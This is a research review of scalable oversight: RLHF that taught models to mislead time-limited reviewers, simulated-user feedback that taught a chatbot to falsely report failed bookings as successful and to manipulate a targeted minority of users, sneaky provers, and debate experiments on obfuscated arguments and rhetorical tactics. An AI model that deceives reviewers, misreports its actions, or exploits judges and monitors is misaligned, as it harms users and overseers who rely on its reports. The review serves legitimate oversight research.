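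The reply is convincing that nobody designed the reward to produce invented statistics, but less convincing that the setup was realistic. Reviewers in the study had three minutes and the passage, so they could look up a quotation, but the reward model couldn't. In the earlier debate experiments that the reply cites as precedents, judges who couldn't read the story had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Reviewers' lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model answering the question.

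The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", an example of a problem that researchers build to study it. This is a reasonable description, but the paper made the stronger claim that the behaviour emerged under a standard RLHF pipeline.

One result in the original paper still supports its conclusion. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved on both tasks, and the false acceptance rate rose far less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But on the reading questions, the correctness reward didn't depend on the model's arguments, so it gave the model no incentive to make them more persuasive. The result also shows that the model could learn to answer some reading questions better, though it isn't clear whether those runs used the same shortened stories.

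### What remains of the finding

The human results hold regardless of how the model came to write these outputs. Competent reviewers accepted more wrong outputs after the training than before, even though they had the passage or the code, a few minutes to check it, and a bonus for being right. A team that relies on quick human checks should assume that outputs like these would get past those checks.

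It is much less clear that standard RLHF produces misleading outputs. On the QuALITY reading questions, the training left the model almost no way to gain by being right. In ordinary training, the reward model and the language model usually both see the material that the question is about, so accuracy and persuasiveness can improve together. The effect sizes reported on QuALITY therefore shouldn't be used to estimate effects in commercial models. This objection applies less to the APPS result, but that result comes from ten reviewers and a reward that the researchers wrote by hand.

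The setup may better represent tasks that are too hard for reviewers to judge. If reviewers can't judge a proof at all, for example, their ratings contain hardly any information about whether it is correct, and a reward model trained on those ratings is at almost as great a disadvantage as one that has never seen the story. The experiment is then evidence about what training could do where human checking has largely failed, and weaker evidence about tasks where reviewers still catch a good share of the errors.

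Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect their model's wrong programs from its internal activations. The same kind of probe had scored 99.3 percent, where 50 is chance, at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model trained with the flawed reward, it did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that detectors developed on deliberate deception may not work on the unintended kind. A simpler explanation is that a small model's activations often contain no sign that its program is wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect.

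### Ratings from users

The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading behaviour. Carroll had earlier co-led an experiment on feedback from chatbot users rather than paid reviewers. Users' ratings are free and plentiful, but users see only part of what a system does and may be pleased with an answer that later turns out badly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, Llama 3 held conversations with the simulated users, who rated them, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

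One of the four scenarios is close to the problem that a reviewer of an AI agent faces. The user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as though it hadn't tried yet and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In other scenarios, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage drug use by people who wanted encouragement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the chatbot had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first.

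Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran the same experiment with only a small share of users who would. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved badly only with them. A developer reading conversations at random would need to read about 150 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such user (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), and would still have to notice the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

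Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the drug-use scenario but raised the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, making it look safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking. That is harder to catch because advice against a trip can be honest.

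Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning first would not have reliably exposed it. In its reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. A reviewer who checked whether the reasoning supported the reply would often have found that it did.

No real person took part in this experiment, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users easy to exploit. The experiment shows what a chatbot can learn from bad ratings but doesn't measure how often users give them. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' human study as support for their own results, but that support is now weaker. They also point out that paid reviewers are harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the reviewer who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on reviewers in general.

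In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of release because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company's automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

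This episode is the best evidence that the incentive matters outside the laboratory, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects. The failure also differed from sophistry, because the problem came to light when many users noticed the flattery and complained. Users would not have noticed in the same way if the model had become better at hiding errors. But the episode shows that a worse model can still do well on a developer's usual measurements, including users' preferences.

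### Training models to write solutions that are easier to check

If training can make errors harder to spot, it might also make them easier to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct.

A model trained only to reach the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution could reliably tell right from wrong before the model was trained this way, but were noticeably slower and less accurate afterwards. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

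So even a perfect reward for correctness doesn't produce work that people can check. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that models rewarded for correctness misled reviewers much less, because people who can't follow a solution may reject good work rather than accept bad work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers to the reading questions, reviewers found the explanations unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection.

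To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

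No real model achieves either perfectly, so the researchers tried to get closer over several rounds. In each round, they first trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers. Then they trained the prover, instructing it to be helpful in half the cases and sneaky in the other half. A helpful prover should convince the verifier with a correct solution, and a sneaky one should convince it with an incorrect solution. They then trained the next verifier on these new solutions, including the ones that had fooled the previous verifier.

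The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

reward = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A helpful prover therefore gets 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for an incorrect one with the same score. If its solution is less convincing than average, it gets −1 even if the solution is correct. This rewards the prover for writing correct solutions that a weaker model can follow.

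The researchers also tried a more obvious reward, which gave every solution that fitted its prover's role the verifier's score and all others a fixed penalty, but it worked less well. They suspect the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. The same could happen to a human reviewer who practises on planted errors that all look alike.

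The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth as much, the later training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

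The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before any training, although it solved substantially more problems. It was still less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid this loss by working out the answer in one text and writing a separate proof for the reader.

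Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors had become subtler. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one might be sound except for a single phrase translated into the wrong equation. But this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. So there is stronger evidence for honest solutions than for deceptive ones that people find solutions easier to check when a small model finds them easier to check.

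The human results are also limited because they mainly cover accuracy and time, without separate rates for accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. The problems were easy enough that most adults could have solved them given more than 45 seconds. The experiment therefore shows that clearer writing helps people who are in a hurry, but not that it helps people check work they couldn't do themselves, where it would matter most.

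The method also needs problems with known answers, because both rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately chose this easier case and left training without known answers for later. A developer who has answers to some problems could train on those and hope that the clearer style carries over to the rest. The sneaky prover might also be useful, since it produces subtle errors on demand. The researchers suggest training critics on these errors, which could spare contractors some of the work of planting errors by hand.

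## What the findings mean for human judges in debate

Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Debate gives the checker a second strong model, which wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

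In a debate, each model states an answer, then they take turns making short statements until the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge would only have to follow the exchange, because Alice raises the passport problem.

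In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, says which one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues show that debate can in principle settle every question in PSPACE, a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. This result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes in simple checks.

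When real people judge debates about ordinary questions, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### What has to be true for debate to work

The central claim combines four premises:

1. The opponent can find the flaw in a wrong answer.
2. The opponent can state the flaw in a form that the judge can check.
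3. The judge accepts true objections more often than false ones.
4. Training does not find objections that exploit the judge.

An example with invented numbers shows how the last two interact. A judge accepts 80 percent of true objections and 30 percent of false ones. If half of all objections are true, the judge is right 75 percent of the time:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.75

If training makes false objections more convincing, so that the judge accepts 60 percent of them, accuracy falls to 60 percent, even though the judge recognises true objections as well as before. Debaters who succeed with false objections will probably make more of them. If 80 percent of objections are then false, accuracy falls to 48 percent, which is worse than chance.

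Whether training rewards honesty depends on how judges' mistakes are spread across questions, as well as on their average accuracy. Suppose judges are right 84 percent of the time. If their mistakes are random, the honest debater wins most debates on every question, and training favours honesty. But if all judges choose the wrong answer on the same 16 percent of questions, training rewards lying on those questions.

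Adding judges helps only when their mistakes are random. If three judges decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time. On a misleading question, where each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35 percent of the time.

### Debates about a text

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges with limited time to look at the text did no better when they also had the arguments.

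A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument to each side. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of an initial group, had up to five minutes for each decision. They could see the passage and the quotations the writers had picked out. They were right 74.8 percent of the time without the arguments and 72.2 percent with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be chance. The quotations alone had improved accuracy in the first study, as they did at first for Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers.

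*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with judges who could not read the passage. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges on questions about science fiction stories. Debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

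The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage: judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, often repeated quotations it had already used, and was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

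Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a benefit with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, write 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. The 21 judges were selected for how much they agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions. The judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

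### Debates about contested claims and science

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. People often have strong views on these, whereas judges have no prior opinion about a story they have never read. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific references argued for and against a claim over three rounds, and judges could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61 to 60 percent.

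In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge read one debate of at most 600 words.

The table gives accuracy in each experiment. Arrows show judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

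| Experiment | Could judges read the text? | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes, for a few minutes | 75% | – | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | No | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | No | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | No | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | No single text | – | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
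| Carro and colleagues | No single text | – | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Much of the 16-point gain in the last row, apparently the largest effect of debate on people's existing beliefs, may come from the low starting point. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gone from 41 to about 50 percent. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so their true accuracy afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 68 percent. The difference from consultancy's 49 percent could also be due to chance. A larger pool, which included people who read a debate before discussing it in groups, was right 61 percent of the time after reading. Debate therefore probably helped, though only modestly.

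The group discussions did not improve accuracy, which was 63 percent before them and 62 percent after. Combining judges' separate verdicts by vote gave accuracies of 62 to 65 percent. A team that wants several judges should probably have them vote without discussing the case.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in several of these experiments. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts in which judges were at least 75 percent confident, 65 percent of the questions remained, and 94 percent of those verdicts were right. In Carro and colleagues' pool, the same cut-off gave 74 percent accuracy. But judges can still be badly overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who immediately answered "50 percent" and stopped would have scored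 −1. The average score in human debates was −0.89, barely better, because a few very confident mistakes offset the gains from many correct verdicts.

### How hiding the passage affects the results

Researchers hide the passage to imitate a future in which AI systems know things their judges don't. This makes sense, but it makes debate look more useful than it would be on many real questions.

Judges who haven't read the story start with almost no information about it, so any relevant quotation helps them, even if nobody argues the other side. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges with no help were right 60 percent of the time. Consultancy, which has no opponent, raised that to 78 percent, and debate raised it to 88 percent. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the passage themselves, and the arguments did not make them more accurate.

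Flaws are also unusually easy to prove when the debate is about a story hidden from the judge, because all the evidence is in one text and software guarantees that quotations are real. An honest debater who finds the right sentence can show it to the judge. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. These experiments therefore largely assume that debaters can state flaws in a form the judge can check. They don't test whether debaters can do so when an argument depends on knowledge that a model picked up in training and can't easily cite, or on a chain of reasoning that the judge can't follow.

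The experiments show that debate can save a judge a lot of reading. In Michael and colleagues' study, debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, yet judges came within about nine points of the accuracy the researchers estimated was achievable. This saving would help someone check an answer based on thousands of pages, provided that software can verify the quotations.

Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work suggests that debate helps less reliably when nothing is hidden from the judge. They report that in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. The judges in that study were language models, so the result may not carry over to people. Carro and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers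 from wrong ones.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy, the baseline for debate, as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single model tries to persuade a person and may be lying. The expert argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the expert will be correct only 50 percent of the time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. In ordinary use, though, nobody forces the model to argue for a wrong answer. It usually gives the answer it rates as most likely, which may be right 80 or 90 percent of the time, and a judge who accepts that answer without checking will be right just as often.

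In open consultancy, the AI chooses which side to argue. Recchia and colleagues credit the idea to Roger (2024), who also wanted to train the AI to justify its choice as convincingly as possible, so that debate would be compared with a strong alternative. They note that researchers have found open consultancy hard to beat even without this training.

The published figures make it possible to estimate how accurate an AI would have to be for open consultancy to match debate. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40 percent of the time. If half the consultants were honest, judges were right about 88 percent of the time with those. Suppose that the expert instead picks the right side on a share p of the questions, and that judges behave as before. Then

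accuracy = 0.88p + 0.60(1 − p)

Open consultancy would match debate's 84 percent accuracy if the AI were right about 86 percent of the time. For Rahman and colleagues' claims, judges were 84 percent accurate when the consultant was right and 37 percent accurate when it was wrong, so open consultancy would match debate's 70 percent if the AI were right about 70 percent of the time. In both cases, a judge who accepted every answer would need an AI of about the same accuracy to match debate. These estimates are rough because judges would probably trust the AI more if they knew it had chosen its side.

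Ordinary consultancy can force the consultant to defend a false answer, so debate outperforming it doesn't show that a team should replace a single reliable model with a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing debate with a consultant that isn't forced to defend falsehoods, and by making the opponent in the debate more like a verifier than an advocate.

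Still, researchers have reasons to assign wrong answers. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, an experiment with 200 questions has only about ten errors, too few to show whether judges notice them. Judges who accept every answer would also accept false answers from a deceptive model on the questions that matter most.

The experiments also assign one debater to lie, whereas Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers and even agree, and hope that training will make both honest. A judge's accuracy in these experiments is therefore better treated as evidence of whether lying would help a debater win, not as a forecast of how often a trained system would be wrong.

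### Whether judges can tell true objections from false ones

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges accepted true objections more often than false ones, but a single articulate AI often persuaded them to give up a correct answer. When the AI consultant argued against a judge's first verdict, judges changed their minds 75 percent of the time if they had been wrong and the consultant was right, and 51 percent of the time if they had been right and the consultant was wrong.

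Adding an opponent made false objections much less effective. Among people with mainstream beliefs, consultancy led 36 percent of those who started with the right answer to abandon it, while debate led only 13 percent to abandon it. Debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy in this group, since about 42 percent of those who started with the wrong answer changed to the right one under either method. (These figures are calculated from the published percentages.) Debate's advantage therefore came almost entirely from protecting people who were already right. The sceptics gained from both methods, and the difference between the two was small enough to be chance.

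This is encouraging for a reviewer who usually has some idea of the right answer, but less so for the case debate was proposed to address, where the judge starts without a reliable opinion.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway judges when the evidence stays the same. Each of 369 people read one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use one tactic: repeating an early impression, including logical fallacies, adding jargon, or making the argument longer. In some debates the rewritten side accused the real culprit, and in others it accused an innocent person.

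The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked for true and false accusations alike, so they didn't favour lying as such. The researchers didn't test what happens when both debaters use them, but the effects might largely cancel out, though the judge would still have a harder time.

Two features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the side using it and none away, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might sway judges less. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the fallacy or the empty jargon to the judge, which is how debate is meant to deal with such tactics. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48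 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Pointing out a tactic might therefore help, although people who notice tactics may just be better judges.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the innocent suspects may have looked guiltier in one pair. A team should still vary the speaking order, because the experiment can't rule out a large effect.

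Average accuracy was a little above 50 percent, so debate gave these judges very little help in finding the culprit. The researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious. Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. This difference may reflect which stories had useful physical evidence, but researchers could easily test whether telling judges to look for it helps.

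### Whether the opponent can find and prove the flaw

Even a perfect judge can choose wrongly if the debaters leave out an important objection. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen human debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater didn't use important evidence from the story, and in 21 percent the debaters didn't properly answer each other. Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments for the right answer were the most common cause of mistakes. Better debaters could avoid these failures, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers.

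Judges caused some of the errors themselves. In 38 percent of the debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in a quarter they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. (One debate could have several causes of error.) Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round in every debate, and another round whenever the judge changes sides. This would take little extra effort, and any team that runs debates could adopt it.

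A debater may also find a flaw without being able to prove it. Saunders and colleagues found that a model can rate a summary as flawed without naming the flaw (the discriminator-critique gap). Irving and colleagues foresaw a related problem with a proof thousands of pages long. If one debater names the first mistake, the two can narrow their disagreement to a single inference, but the judge may then have to check a step full of unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues thought this might work if the step depended only on logic, but they expected readers to feel uneasy about it.

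Other judgements don't narrow down to one step. A doctor may reach a diagnosis from ten weak signs. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise how the signs add up and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They acknowledge that this might give the wrong result when the evidence combines in complicated ways.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify, instead of each trying to win. This could remove some of the incentive for empty rhetoric. But it also removes the incentive to find an opponent's mistakes, so it presumably depends more on the systems cooperating honestly.

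### Wrong arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A more fundamental difficulty is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. The opponent knows the conclusion is false, and therefore that the argument contains a mistake, but can't find it. The dishonest debater may not know where the mistake is either.

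Suppose, for example, that N is a 600-digit product of two primes. A quick test proves that N is not prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false, and an opponent who has to pick one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise, the debate ends with the judge confirming that some number does not divide N, as the dishonest debater said.

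In this example, the judge could accept the quick test as proof. Most questions have no such test, and explaining the opponent's reasons for rejecting the conclusion may be as hard as finding the mistake. The judge also can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because many true conclusions need them.

The debate about counting primes avoided this problem only because the theory assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption for some questions. It describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computation. But that side still needs a strategy it can carry out within the limit, and it may not have one against an obfuscated argument.

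Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied to the problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, which gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that is simple enough for the judge to decide.

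The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, it can assign each of the 1,000 statements a 99.9 percent probability of being true, which is correct on average. The argument as a whole is still unconvincing, because if the statements were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To win, the prover would have to identify a statement whose estimate is wrong and whether that estimate is too high or too low. It can't do this reliably, because it can't locate the flaw either.

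The method puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose that N is prime and all 1,000 statements are true. An estimator that can't tell the two cases apart would still give each statement a 99.9 percent chance of being true, and the prover could show only that each estimate was a tenth of a percentage point too low. The method therefore works only if true answers have arguments that still hold up when the estimates are slightly off, a condition called stability. For some true answers, the prover may not be able to find such an argument.

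Prover-estimator debate also needs a competent judge. A person has to decide the simple claims on which debates end, and someone has to make sure that the smaller claims support the larger one. Random mistakes may average out over many debates, but debaters can learn to steer towards claims on which people consistently make the same mistake. Carro and colleagues list the method among the theoretical work on debate, and none of the experiments with human judges described here used it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is unusually explicit about its dependence on human competence. Its guarantees require the user to supply how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

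### What training might do to the judge

The debaters in these experiments were people, or models that followed instructions. None were trained against human judges, so the premise that training won't teach debaters to exploit people has the least evidence.

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, mainly by writing several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a preference model rated most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. Verdicts became less accurate when the judge heard only a consultant, who has no opponent, and that consultant became more persuasive. Supporters of debate would predict this difference, since a dishonest debater who becomes more persuasive also faces a more persuasive opponent.

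But choosing the best of 16 attempts applies only mild pressure. Reinforcement learning repeats such choices thousands of times and changes the model itself, so it can find tactics that the original model would almost never have tried. Khan and colleagues' models had also already been trained in ways that made them inclined to be honest, and their judges could rely on verified quotations. Michael and colleagues add that their student debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy.

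Researchers have begun to train debaters using AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, one 2026 experiment improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training on an AI's ratings. So an opponent may reduce exploitation of the judge without eliminating it. Because the judges were AIs, we can't tell from these results which tactics would work on people.

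Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues propose that a reward model trained on people's verdicts judge most of the debates. They expect this to be manageable because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Carro and colleagues' results raise some doubt about that. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

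Debaters could also learn to exploit such a reward model, as they could any other. Unlike the one in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, it would need at least the evidence that human judges have and a way to tell real quotations from invented ones.
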